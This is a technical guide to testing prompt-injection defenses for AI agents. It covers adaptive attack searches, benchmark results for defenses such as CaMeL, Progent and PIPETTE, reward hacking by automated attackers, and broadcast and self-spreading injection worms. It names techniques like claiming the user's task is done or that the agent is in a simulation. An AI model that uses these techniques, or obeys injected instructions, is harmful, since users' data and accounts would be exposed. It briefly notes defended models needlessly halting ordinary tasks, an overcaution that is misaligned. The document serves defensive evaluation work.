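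The test provides little evidence about adaptive attackers. Going by the percentages, the standard template beat Progent 17 times in 336 runs on Banking and Slack, and the adaptive template beat it 13 times. The adaptive template did worse on Slack but better on Banking, where it succeeded eight times and the standard template four. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss that increase as within one standard deviation, although it is larger than either standard deviation they report. There were still too few successes to show a real difference.

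The researchers suspect that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. If so, the low attack success rate (ASR) may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. They did not revise the template after failures, run a gradient attack, or try to reach the attacker's goal using only permitted actions. They call the result preliminary and say it does not establish that such defenses are harder to beat.

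### AutoDojo's results

Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo, whose attacker rewrites injections over six rounds, to test four defenses that work outside the model: CaMeL, Progent, DRIFT, and ROPE. DRIFT plans the tool calls in advance but also uses a language model to judge new instructions. ROPE, which several of the same researchers developed, blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted content.

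In the table, each cell gives the ASR of AgentDojo's template, then AutoDojo's, with utility in the absence of an attack in parentheses.

| Model | Utility with no defense | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 8.2% → 7.7% (63.2%) | 2.6% → 6.4% (49.1%) | 0.0% → 0.0% (26.3%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 1.8% → 1.5% (73.7%) | 0.3% → 1.0% (50.9%) | 1.8% → 1.8% (52.6%) |
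| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 1.5% → 3.6% (57.9%) | 3.9% → 9.0% (66.7%) | 0.3% → 0.3% (28.1%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 2.8% → 4.6% (78.9%) | 1.3% → 2.8% (59.6%) | 0.8% → 0.5% (38.6%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 0.0% → 0.5% (63.2%) | 0.3% → 1.5% (45.6%) | 0.3% → 0.5% (40.4%) |

Adaptation made almost no difference against CaMeL, as expected from its design. It more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on every model, probably because DRIFT still relies on a model's judgment of text. The figures for Progent and DRIFT may be too low, since AutoDojo adapted its attacks to versions with a cheaper helper model than those in the final test.

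CaMeL's seven losses on GPT-5.4-mini all came from the Travel environment. This may be because some attacker goals there involve only what the agent tells the user, which CaMeL doesn't try to control. A tester should read the transcripts of such losses before counting them as failures of the policy.

CaMeL also reduced utility by 25 to 51 percentage points. Its developers reported a much smaller loss with OpenAI's o3, which completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Writing a complete program in advance may be harder for the small models that Ma and colleagues used.

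Open-ended tasks were easier to attack even without a defense. On GPT-4o-mini, the template succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the user specified everything and 87.5% where the user left the action open. Ma and colleagues report that Progent, DRIFT and ROPE avoided this pattern, with attacks succeeding in at most 11% of cases in every group. In their full results, however, AutoDojo succeeded against Progent on DeepSeek-v4-Flash in five of the 24 most open cases (20.8%).

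Some of the defenses' success on open-ended tasks may come from preventing the agent from changing anything. For many of these tasks, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read data, which blocks the attacker's payment but also any changes the user wanted.

The loss of utility can be large on AgentDyn, the benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of the user's tasks, down from 46.7%, and AutoDojo achieved the attacker's goal in 12.7% of cases. With ROPE, utility was 43.3% and ASR was 2.9%. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs detailed policies for each environment. They cite an earlier test by AgentDyn's developers in which CaMeL's ASR and utility were both zero on every model.

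### What an adaptive attacker targets

The attacker's easiest route is often an action that the user's task requires. *PlanGuard* (2026), which describes another planning defense, acknowledges this problem. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the defense's planner can confirm that a payment is appropriate but cannot independently check the payee. Programming agents have a similar problem with permitted commands. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* notes that developers routinely allow commands that run tests or install packages, and that an attacker who controls the files or packages involved can use these commands to run any code.

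Loosely written policies give the attacker more of these actions. A rule that allows Slack messages to anyone is far more useful to an attacker trying to steal data than one that allows them only to the user. Adapting a defense to a different product can also weaken it. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent to check an agent's shell commands and tested both adaptations on five models. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack success rate was statistically indistinguishable from the undefended agent's. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but a company that builds its own version can't assume that the original's results will apply to it.

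Wrong labels let untrusted data pass as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the deployed version of FIDES, data that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted. Users can also paste a stranger's text into their own request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the same problem between agents. One agent reads an injection in a database and passes it to a second agent, whose planning model treats the message as a request.

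Finally, the attacker can target the person who approves actions. A convincing invoice may fool the user as well as the agent. Frequent approval requests make this easier, because people stop reading them closely. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. But if an agent makes five updates per task and its user gives it 20 tasks a day, the user would still get six requests a day.

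### Testing the policy, the labels and the approval step

Because ordinary software enforces the rules, a tester can check each part without first having to fool the agent.

To test a policy that restricts an agent's tool calls, the tester lists, for each user task, the calls that would achieve the attacker's goals, including calls that use only the tools the task needs. The tester submits these calls directly to the enforcement software and counts how many it allows, then submits the calls the user's task requires and counts how many it blocks. If a language model writes the policy, the tester generates it several times for each task, since the rules may vary. If the model can also update the policy, the tester runs an adaptive search on that model alone and counts an attempt as successful when the new policy would allow the harmful call. The test includes updates that add one permission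 and remove another, because these neither simply widen nor simply narrow the policy.

Testers can check a defense that labels untrusted data by putting a unique, harmless value, such as an invented account number, in every place an outsider can write to. They then have the agent copy the value, summarize it, save it to a file, read it back and pass it to another agent. The value should still be labeled untrusted at the end of each route. The tests should cover individual fields as well as whole records, since an email's date may come from a trusted server while its body comes from a stranger. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), CaMeL labeled individual fields and kept the attack success rate near 1%, but the agent completed only about 13% of user tasks even without an attack.

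To test a defense that requires a person to approve the agent's actions, testers should run the test once with every approval request granted and once with every request refused. They should then show a mixture of legitimate and malicious requests to people who resemble the product's users, without saying which are which, and record how many of each kind the participants approve. They should also count the approval requests that appear during harmless work.

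After these separate tests, testers should run the complete agent against an attacker who knows the policy, the labeling rules and the wording of the approval requests. Some tasks should require an action that depends on outside content, or whose details do. For each failed attack, testers should record whether the software blocked a harmful call or the agent never attempted one, since only a blocked call shows that the defense worked.

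The results should show ASR and utility together for each approval setting, as in this invented example:

| Setting | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 40% | 70% |
| Defense, every request refused | 1% | 35% |
| Defense, every request approved | 12% | 66% |

The 1% would be misleading on its own, because the agent achieves it only by losing half of its useful work. If people in the approval test accept 30% of the malicious requests, and each attack that depends on approval needs only one approval, the expected ASR is about 4% (1% plus 30% of the 11 percentage points that depend on approval). Utility would depend on how many legitimate requests the same people accept.

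## Telling a robust agent from a weak attack

A low attack success rate (ASR) against an adaptive attacker may mean that the agent is hard to hijack or that the attack is weak, and a tester needs other evidence to tell which. Either could explain Progent's 2.6% in the LaunchSafe test, because the only adaptive attack was one handwritten template that nobody revised.

### An attacker that never gets started

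Dhouib and colleagues had this problem when they tried to test RAISED, their training defense, against an adaptive attacker. They ran PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, using its developers' code and protocol. For most combinations of model and defense, the reward stayed at exactly zero. They left the runs out of their results rather than report an ASR of 0%, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

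PISmith learns nothing until an injection succeeds, so runs in which every attempt fails amount to repeated guessing by an untrained model. They show that the agents resisted those guesses, but a fixed suite could have shown much the same thing.

Dhouib and colleagues don't say which combinations gave PISmith zero reward, so we don't know how it did against models without a defense. AgentDojo's attacks had succeeded against undefended Gemma in 39.5% of cases, so if PISmith's reward was zero there too, the attack was clearly at fault. PISmith does work in some settings, since it had beaten the smaller Meta-SecAlign on most attempts.

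Dhouib and colleagues explain that a more useful reward would have required changing PISmith's protocol, which they considered outside the scope of their work. They were right not to claim robustness, but adaptive testing normally includes such changes. They could have added a critic to score failed attempts, or trained the attacker on an easier model at the same time. Until someone does this, nobody knows how well RAISED withstands an adaptive attacker.

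### Trying the attack where it should work

The simplest way to check an attack is to run it on an agent it should beat. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this while testing its own method of training agents to resist injections. It used two search attacks with about 250 queries per scenario. One was an evolutionary search like that of Nasr and colleagues. The other, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), branches from a few starting injections and drops the branches that a judge model scores poorly.

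The table shows how many of 40 AgentDojo scenarios each attack won. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are other training defenses.

| Model | Added defense | TAP | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
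| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 20 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2 | 4 |

The result for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is good evidence that PIPETTE helps. The evolutionary search succeeded in 37 scenarios without PIPETTE and only 4 with it, so the low number can't be due to an attack that never works.

The Llama result is much weaker evidence, because the same search succeeded in only 7 scenarios when Llama had no defense. A static attack that imitates the model's chat formatting did better on undefended Llama, succeeding in 30% of a larger set of 420 cases with one try per case. A search with 250 tries should match that. The model that wrote the search's injections had only 4 billion parameters and started from a description of the attacker's goal, with no known templates to improve on.

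The attackers also had no instructions about PIPETTE, although He and colleagues assume in their threat model that a real attacker knows the defense. This could matter, since knowing the defense helped Nasr and colleagues' search against MELON. He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might raise success rates.

Some agents have no undefended version to test. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B from the start to put trusted instructions first, and a commercial model's developer may not offer a copy without such training. The tester can instead try the attack on a different model known to be vulnerable. If the attack succeeds, the attack software works, though the attack may still suit one model better than the other.

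### What hard cases can and can't show

He and colleagues chose the 40 scenarios because static attacks had already succeeded in them against an undefended small model, Qwen3-4B. They did this to save money, since running both searches on all 420 cases could have taken more than 200,000 agent runs per row of results.

Choosing weak cases makes failures easier to interpret. In each scenario, at least one agent has read the injection and carried out the attacker's task, so the task is possible. But the resulting ASR is a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed in ordinary scenarios. The cases were also weak for Qwen3-4B in particular, which may be another reason the search did badly on Llama.

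This choice can distort a comparison between static and adaptive attacks. An earlier paper by the same team, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defenses. On Qwen3-4B, the average ASR was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. But the static figure came from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from 40 vulnerable ones, so the choice of cases probably accounts for part of the difference. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have shown how much.

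### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

A large number of successful injections doesn't necessarily prove that an attack is strong. The PIPETTE study (He et al.) ran two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice cases from the AgentDyn benchmark. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith produced 7,132 successful injections and succeeded at least once in 69% of the cases. RL-Hammer made twice as many attempts but produced 4,282 successful injections and succeeded at least once in 33% of the cases.

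He and colleagues then trained copies of the model on each collection. In one version, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when there was no injection. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's task. They tested every copy on the 40 hard AgentDojo scenarios with three attacks that the model hadn't trained on: TAP, the evolutionary search and the static chat-formatting attack. The table gives the number of scenarios in which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

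| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave worse results than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. Only the first difference is large, and the others are only one or two scenarios. Even the gap between 11 and 19 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two results were independent. The study is therefore modest evidence that PISmith's attacks were worse training material, and stronger evidence that 67% more successful attacks didn't bring a clear improvement.

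He and colleagues think that both attackers kept rewording a few techniques, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. PISmith and RL-Hammer do encourage variety, but they do so by rewarding differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could earn such a reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To count techniques instead of wordings, He and colleagues used the following method.

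1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. Software turns the descriptions into vectors and finds 32 recurring components, each of which stands for a technique.
3. For a new injection, the software picks the techniques that best match its description.
4. A second language model rates how fully those techniques explain the new injection. The rating becomes a score from 0 (a new technique) to 1 (a familiar one).

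They applied this to the chat-formatting attacks, which neither attacker had seen. A collection that kept gaining techniques should have explained these attacks better as it grew. But RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, while PISmith's stopped rising or fell after about the first fifth of its training.

PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward for new techniques:

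S · (1 − E)

S is 1 if the injection succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is the score from step 4. A successful injection that uses a familiar technique therefore gets almost no extra reward. The software rebuilds its list of techniques every 25 training steps, so a new technique soon stops getting extra reward. This attacker reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77 on the unseen attacks. It also produced the largest collection of successful injections, with 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and the models trained on that collection were the most resistant in all four comparisons.

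The explanation is plausible but unproven. A collection can't lose techniques as it grows, so PISmith's falling score must partly reflect how it is measured. He et al. suggest that repeated techniques may crowd out rare ones when the software looks for its 32 components. Both older collections also stopped widening early, so narrowness alone doesn't obviously explain why one was worse than the other. They haven't compared the model's ratings with human judgments, and they don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

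An attacker that has settled on one technique can mislead testers. If the agent's developer has already trained against that technique, the attacker will fail almost everywhere and the agent will look robust. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* therefore advises customers to ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered, since the number of successful attacks mostly reflects how much testing was done.

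A tester can count injection techniques against a fixed list or a growing one. *AutoPI* (2026) works through a fixed catalogue and reports how many techniques it covered. This makes different tests easier to compare, but the catalogue can't include a technique that nobody has listed yet. PIPETTE's list can grow, but it depends on a language model's judgment. On a small test, two people can sort the successful injections by hand. If 270 of 300 successes claim that the user's task is finished, the tester has explored one weakness thoroughly and should forbid that claim in the next search.

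### Successes that don't count

A test can also make an agent look weaker than it is. An automated attacker may learn to get a high score without hijacking the agent, which is called reward hacking.

In Nasr and colleagues' attack on StruQ, the attacker's score depended on how probable a target phrase had become. When the attacker could also choose the phrase, it learned to repeat a string many times. The score went up because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, so the higher score was not evidence of whether StruQ kept instructions and data apart. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had exploited the scoring.

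Judge models create a similar risk. For the two jailbreak defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, part of the attacker's score came from a classifier that rates how harmful a reply is. The classifier is itself a machine learning model, so an attacker that optimizes against it for long enough may find replies that it wrongly rates as harmful.

Even random judging errors can greatly inflate the attack success rate (ASR) when an attacker has many tries. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes. In a fixed suite with one attempt per scenario, this adds about one percentage point to the ASR. If an adaptive attacker makes 200 attempts per scenario and the mistakes are independent, the judge will record at least one false success in 87% of scenarios. The tester would see a large gap between static and adaptive attacks even if the agent never obeyed an injection.

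Judges can cause false failures too. TAP drops any branch that its judge scores poorly, so it abandons a promising injection if the judge scores it too low. This may be one reason TAP succeeded in 20 scenarios against GPT-OSS-20B while the evolutionary search, which doesn't prune early, succeeded in 37.

He and colleagues used AgentDojo's program, not their judge model, to check whether an attack had succeeded. Where only a model can judge the result, a person should confirm the first success in each scenario before the search stops.

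### Failures that come from lost ability

An agent can also resist attacks by doing less. In the PIPETTE study, training Llama to copy clean actions from RL-Hammer's cases gave a lower worst-case attack success rate than reinforcement learning, with attacks succeeding in 6 scenarios instead of 10. But the model trained by copying completed only 15% of ordinary user tasks, compared with 30% after reinforcement learning and 40% before any training. It may have resisted some attacks because it was less able to complete any task, including the attacker's.

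Dhouib and colleagues found the same problem with a detector. PromptGuard 2 cut Gemma's ASR on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%. The detector replaces a whole tool result when it flags something suspicious, so the agent also loses the information it needs for the user's task.

A defense may make an agent less useful without much change in its score on the benchmark used for the attacks. Prompt Sandwiching lowered Gemma's utility on AgentDojo by only one percentage point, but Gemma's score on a separate test of tool use over several turns fell from 57% to 33%.

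Training a model to resist injection can cause a subtler failure. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user asked an agent to change a password. The original model used its tools to fetch the verification code and completed the change, but a defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, despite instructions to finish the job alone. Training had repeatedly discouraged the model from following directions in tool results and had given it much less practice with legitimate ones. A utility test should therefore include tasks that the agent can finish only by following directions in a tool result.

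### Seven checks on a low success rate

Before calling an agent robust, the tester should go through these checks.

| Check | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| The attack beats an undefended agent | The attack or its software doesn't work |
| Success rises with the number of queries | The attacker gets no useful feedback, or the search is stuck |
| An attacker with more access does at least as well | The method wastes the extra information |
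| Several restarts give similar results | One run is too unreliable to report |
| The tester tried different methods | The result may reflect the limits of one method |
| Someone read the transcripts | Scoring errors or broken runs may have gone unnoticed |
| The tester measured utility | The agent may be failing at everything |

The first check should also compare the search with a fixed suite. If a template tried once per scenario succeeds in more undefended scenarios than a search with hundreds of queries, the search needs to be fixed.

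When the attack success rate stops rising, or never rises, the reason can be hard to determine. If it stays at zero from the first query to the last, the attacker probably had nothing to learn from. If it rises and then levels off, the remaining scenarios may be hard or the search may be stuck, and trying new starting points can help to tell which. Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel began to work only partway through the attacker's training, so a tester who stopped earlier would have reported that the defense was robust.

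Extra access to a model shouldn't make an attacker less successful, because the attacker can always ignore it. But GCG, which had the weights of the smaller Meta-SecAlign, did far worse against it than RL-Hammer, which didn't use them. Anyone who had run only GCG could have thought the model was more robust than it was.

When restarts disagree, the tester should report both the average result across runs and the number of scenarios in which at least one run succeeded. The tester should report the total number of queries with the second figure, since three runs have three times the query budget of one.

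Different methods count as separate evidence only if they can fail for different reasons. Two searches that use the same attacking model and the same judge share most of their weaknesses.

Transcripts should include the attacker's output as well as the agent's. Models with safety training often refuse to write injections, so He and colleagues used versions with the refusals removed. If the software plants the attacker's refusal in the victim's email and records that the agent ignored it, the test has measured the attacker's safety training rather than the agent's. The agent's transcript can show other faults in the test, such as a crash or an injection in a file that the agent never opened.

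### A test report that fails two checks

Suppose a company adds a defense to its email assistant and reports: "An evolutionary search given details of the defense succeeded in only 2 of 50 scenarios (4%), using up to 200 queries in each." Here are the full results of this invented test.

| Check | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | The search won 5 of 50 scenarios; a template won 14 with one try each | No |
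| More queries | 2 wins after 10 queries, and still 2 after 200 | No |
| More access | 3 wins when the attacker could read the agent's reasoning, 2 when it couldn't | Yes |
| Restarts | 2, 1 and 2 wins | Yes |
| Different methods | A tree search won 1 scenario | Yes |
| Transcripts | Both wins were real, and the agent had read the injection in all 30 failures sampled | Yes |
| Utility | 71% of user tasks completed, compared with 73% without the defense | Yes |

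Even with five of the seven checks passed, the 4% is very weak evidence that the defended agent is robust, because the search did worse than a template on an agent with no defense. The two failed checks also undermine some of the passes, since three searches that all lack useful feedback can be expected to agree with each other.

The company finds that the critic scored nearly every failed injection 1 out of 10, so the search couldn't use the scores to distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. The tree search used the same critic, so its result wasn't independent evidence.

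The company writes clearer scoring instructions for the critic, adds known templates to the starting candidates and repeats the test. The search now succeeds in 41 of 50 scenarios without the defense. With the defense, it succeeds in 6 after 10 queries, 11 after 50 and 17 after 200. The defense helps, but the attacker succeeds in more than eight times as many scenarios as the company first reported.

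The corrected report could read: "Within 200 queries per scenario, our search won 17 of 50 scenarios with the defense and 41 without it. The number of wins was still rising when we stopped." If the company hadn't been able to repair the search, it should have called the adaptive test inconclusive and reported only the fixed suite's results.

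## From success per attempt to harm across many users

A per-attempt attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5% can still lead to serious harm, because an attacker may try hundreds of times and a single injection may reach thousands of agents. Testers therefore need to estimate how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed and how many users one attack could harm.

### Many attempts on one agent

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

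1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Setting this equal to a chosen probability q and solving for k gives the number of attempts the attacker needs:

k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

| Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,302 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 460 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% | 114 |

Nasr and colleagues allowed their search 800 queries per scenario, so 460 attempts is a realistic number for an automated attacker.

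The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt, but scenarios differ. CAISI's test suggested this, since 25 tries raised average success only from 57% to 80%. The average also combines attacks that differ in harm. One of CAISI's five attacker goals was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom note. Success rates for individual goals changed considerably with repetition, so testers should report the success rate after repeated attempts for each goal separately.

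Putting the average p into the formula overstates the attacker's chances whenever p varies between scenarios, because further attempts add nothing in an easy scenario the attacker has already won or in an impossible one.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how large the error can be. On a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, success was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would give 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The results fit much better if we assume that attacks never work in 37% of cases and that each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. This gives 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100.

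Three figures aren't enough to prove that this is what happened, and attacks might succeed against some of the 37% after 1,000 attempts. But if this explanation is roughly right, a second hundred attempts would gain the attacker very little.

The formula can also underestimate the danger. An attacker who learns from failures raises p over repeated attempts, so a rate measured on first attempts is too low for later ones. Attempts within one visit to a website can affect each other too.

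### What developers publish

Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, give attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. The last column of this table shows the rates the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
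| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which also reports that safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Those percentages would fit 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. If the test was that small, the safeguards protected only three more scenarios. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, so a single figure for the model would be nearly meaningless.

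Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the newer Opus 5.5 did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

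The 2.0% for Opus 5 isn't comparable with the 63% for Opus 4.5, because both the attacks and the number of attempts changed. According to TechFeed, Anthropic replaced the older benchmark because Claude models had nearly saturated it. The new one has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Fifteen attempts from such a collection are probably a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who uses hundreds of queries to adapt to one model.

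Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared the Opus 4.8 card with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, which had one score for known attacks on connected services such as email. VentureBeat found no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models.

An attack success rate is hard to use without the number of attempts. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon on Gray Swan's public tracker but doesn't give the number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues hijacked the same model in 34% of scenarios within 320 queries. Both results can be correct, because the attacks differed and the number of attempts probably did too.

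### One injection read by many agents

In a broadcast attack, the attacker places one injection where many users' agents will read it, for example in a popular product review or a mass email. Security writer Daniel Miessler worries about the email version. Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, imagines attackers compiling lists of addresses and waiting until most people have agents reading their mail. This is speculation, but an attacker would have good reason to wait, because the expected number of hijacks grows in proportion to the number of readers:

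expected hijacks = number of agents × chance that each one obeys

If 100,000 agents read an injection that works 0.5% of the time, the expected number of successful attacks is 500, even if the agents' responses aren't independent.

The usual mistake is to estimate harm from the average success rate of all the injections in a test. Suppose 1% of an attacker's injections work half the time and the rest never work, so the average is 0.5%. Over 100,000 attempts, that average would give 500 hijacks. An attacker who tests the injections first and posts the best one can expect 50,000 hijacks, a hundred times as many.

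Testing first takes little effort in this example. With 300 candidates, the attacker has a 95% chance of having at least one that works. Running each candidate five times would expose a working injection 97% of the time and take 1,500 runs in total, all on the attacker's own account. OpenAI's Atlas attacker practiced in a similar way.

A similar pattern appeared in Gray Swan's competition, where people succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had beaten it, at least half worked again. An attacker choosing from those 44 would succeed about a hundred times as often as the average attempt, at least in the scenarios where people had developed them. The rate would probably be lower against strangers with different requests.

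A tester should therefore report the best injection's success rate alongside the average, but must measure the best injection's rate on fresh runs. Suppose 300 injections all have a true success rate of 0.5%, and the tester runs each one ten times. About 15 of them will succeed at least once by luck, so the "best" injection will appear to work at least 10% of the time. The tester can avoid this error by choosing the best injection on one set of runs and measuring its success rate on another. If the new runs also use new user requests, the result is a much better estimate of how often the injection would succeed if broadcast to many users.

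### Injections that work in many places

A broadcast injection reaches different products and tasks, so its success depends on how well it transfers between them. Dziemian and colleagues searched their collection of successful attacks for groups with nearly the same wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, all written by one participant from a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models from several companies.

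This is strong evidence that a single idea can be reused widely with small edits. The 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of nine models and 21 scenarios, so they don't show that one text worked on every model in every scenario. The researchers looked only at successes, so they can't say how often the template failed.

To measure directly how often attacks transfer between models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models from the competition and two others. (They used 2,449 for models that can't read images.) The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

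How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it came from. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same one-way pattern. An attacker who doesn't know which agents will read a page therefore has reason to develop the injection on the most resistant model available before posting it.

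Attackers did less well in the transfer tests by Yang and colleagues and by OpenAI. Attacks written in ordinary language against a very resistant model may transfer better than strings tuned to one model's weights, but none of these studies compared the two under the same conditions. A tester can't assume that a product is safe just because the attacker practiced on another company's model.

### Why identical agents fail together

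The users of one product usually share a model, system prompt and defenses, so an injection that works on one user's agent is more likely to work on another's. This correlation leaves the expected number of hijacks unchanged but makes very large losses more likely.

Consider again an attacker who posts one injection for 100,000 agents, with an average success rate of 0.5%.

- If every injection has the same 0.5% rate and the agents respond independently, the number of hijacks will nearly always be between 450 and 550.
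- If 1% of injections work half the time and the attacker picks one at random, there is a 99% chance of no hijacks and a 1% chance of about 50,000.
- If all the agents always respond alike, there is a 99.5% chance of no hijacks and a 0.5% chance of 100,000.

The expected number is 500 in all three cases. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically falls from that average, is

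√( n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) )

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' outcomes. With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 22 hijacks. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 700. A company that buys insurance or staffs its support desk for 500 hijacks could be badly unprepared.

Differences between users reduce the correlation somewhat. One user asks for a summary, another asks the agent to deal with everything in the inbox, and the same injection may work only on the second request. A tester can estimate this effect by running each injection on many requests and comparing success rates across injections. If a few injections account for nearly all the successes, the correlation is high.

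### What detection and patching do to the count

The figure of 50,000 in the example holds only if nobody intervenes. But a victim may report the attack, and because the agents are identical, the developer can then block it for every user with one fix.

Suppose a fraction d of hijacks leads to a report, r agents read the injection each hour, and the developer needs T hours after the first report to block it. As long as new agents keep reading the injection, the expected total is roughly

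1/d + p · r · T

The first term is the number of hijacks up to the first report, and the second is the number that follow while the developer works on a fix. The table uses assumed rates of 1,000 agents reading the injection each hour and one report per 100 hijacks.

| Injection works | Up to first report | Total with a fix in 1 hour | Total with a fix in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the time | 100 | 105 | 220 |
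| 50% of the time | 100 | 600 | 12,100 |

The speed of the fix matters most for a strong injection, but for a weak one it matters more whether anybody notices. If the agent hides the attack from the user and only one hijack in 1,000 leads to a report, the weak injection will probably reach all 100,000 agents and cause about 500 hijacks without anyone reporting it.

A fix may also be incomplete. Blocking the exact text of an attack does little against an attacker with a template like the one in Gray Swan's competition, who can produce dozens of variants with small edits. The developer can't recall files that hijacked agents have already sent, either. A tester who includes detection in an estimate should measure it, for instance by planting an injection in a trial deployment and timing how long the company takes to notice and block it.

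### Injections that copy themselves

An injection can spread beyond the agents that first read it if it makes each hijacked agent pass it on. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this with Morris-II, a worm that spread among email assistants that retrieve old messages when they write new ones. The security company Radware later showed worm-like spreading through ChatGPT's connections to services such as email, and OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

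On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own automated attackers had found injections of this kind in June, during adversarial training for GPT-5.6. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the training, in which the attacker had GPT-Red's usual goals and the added goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it.

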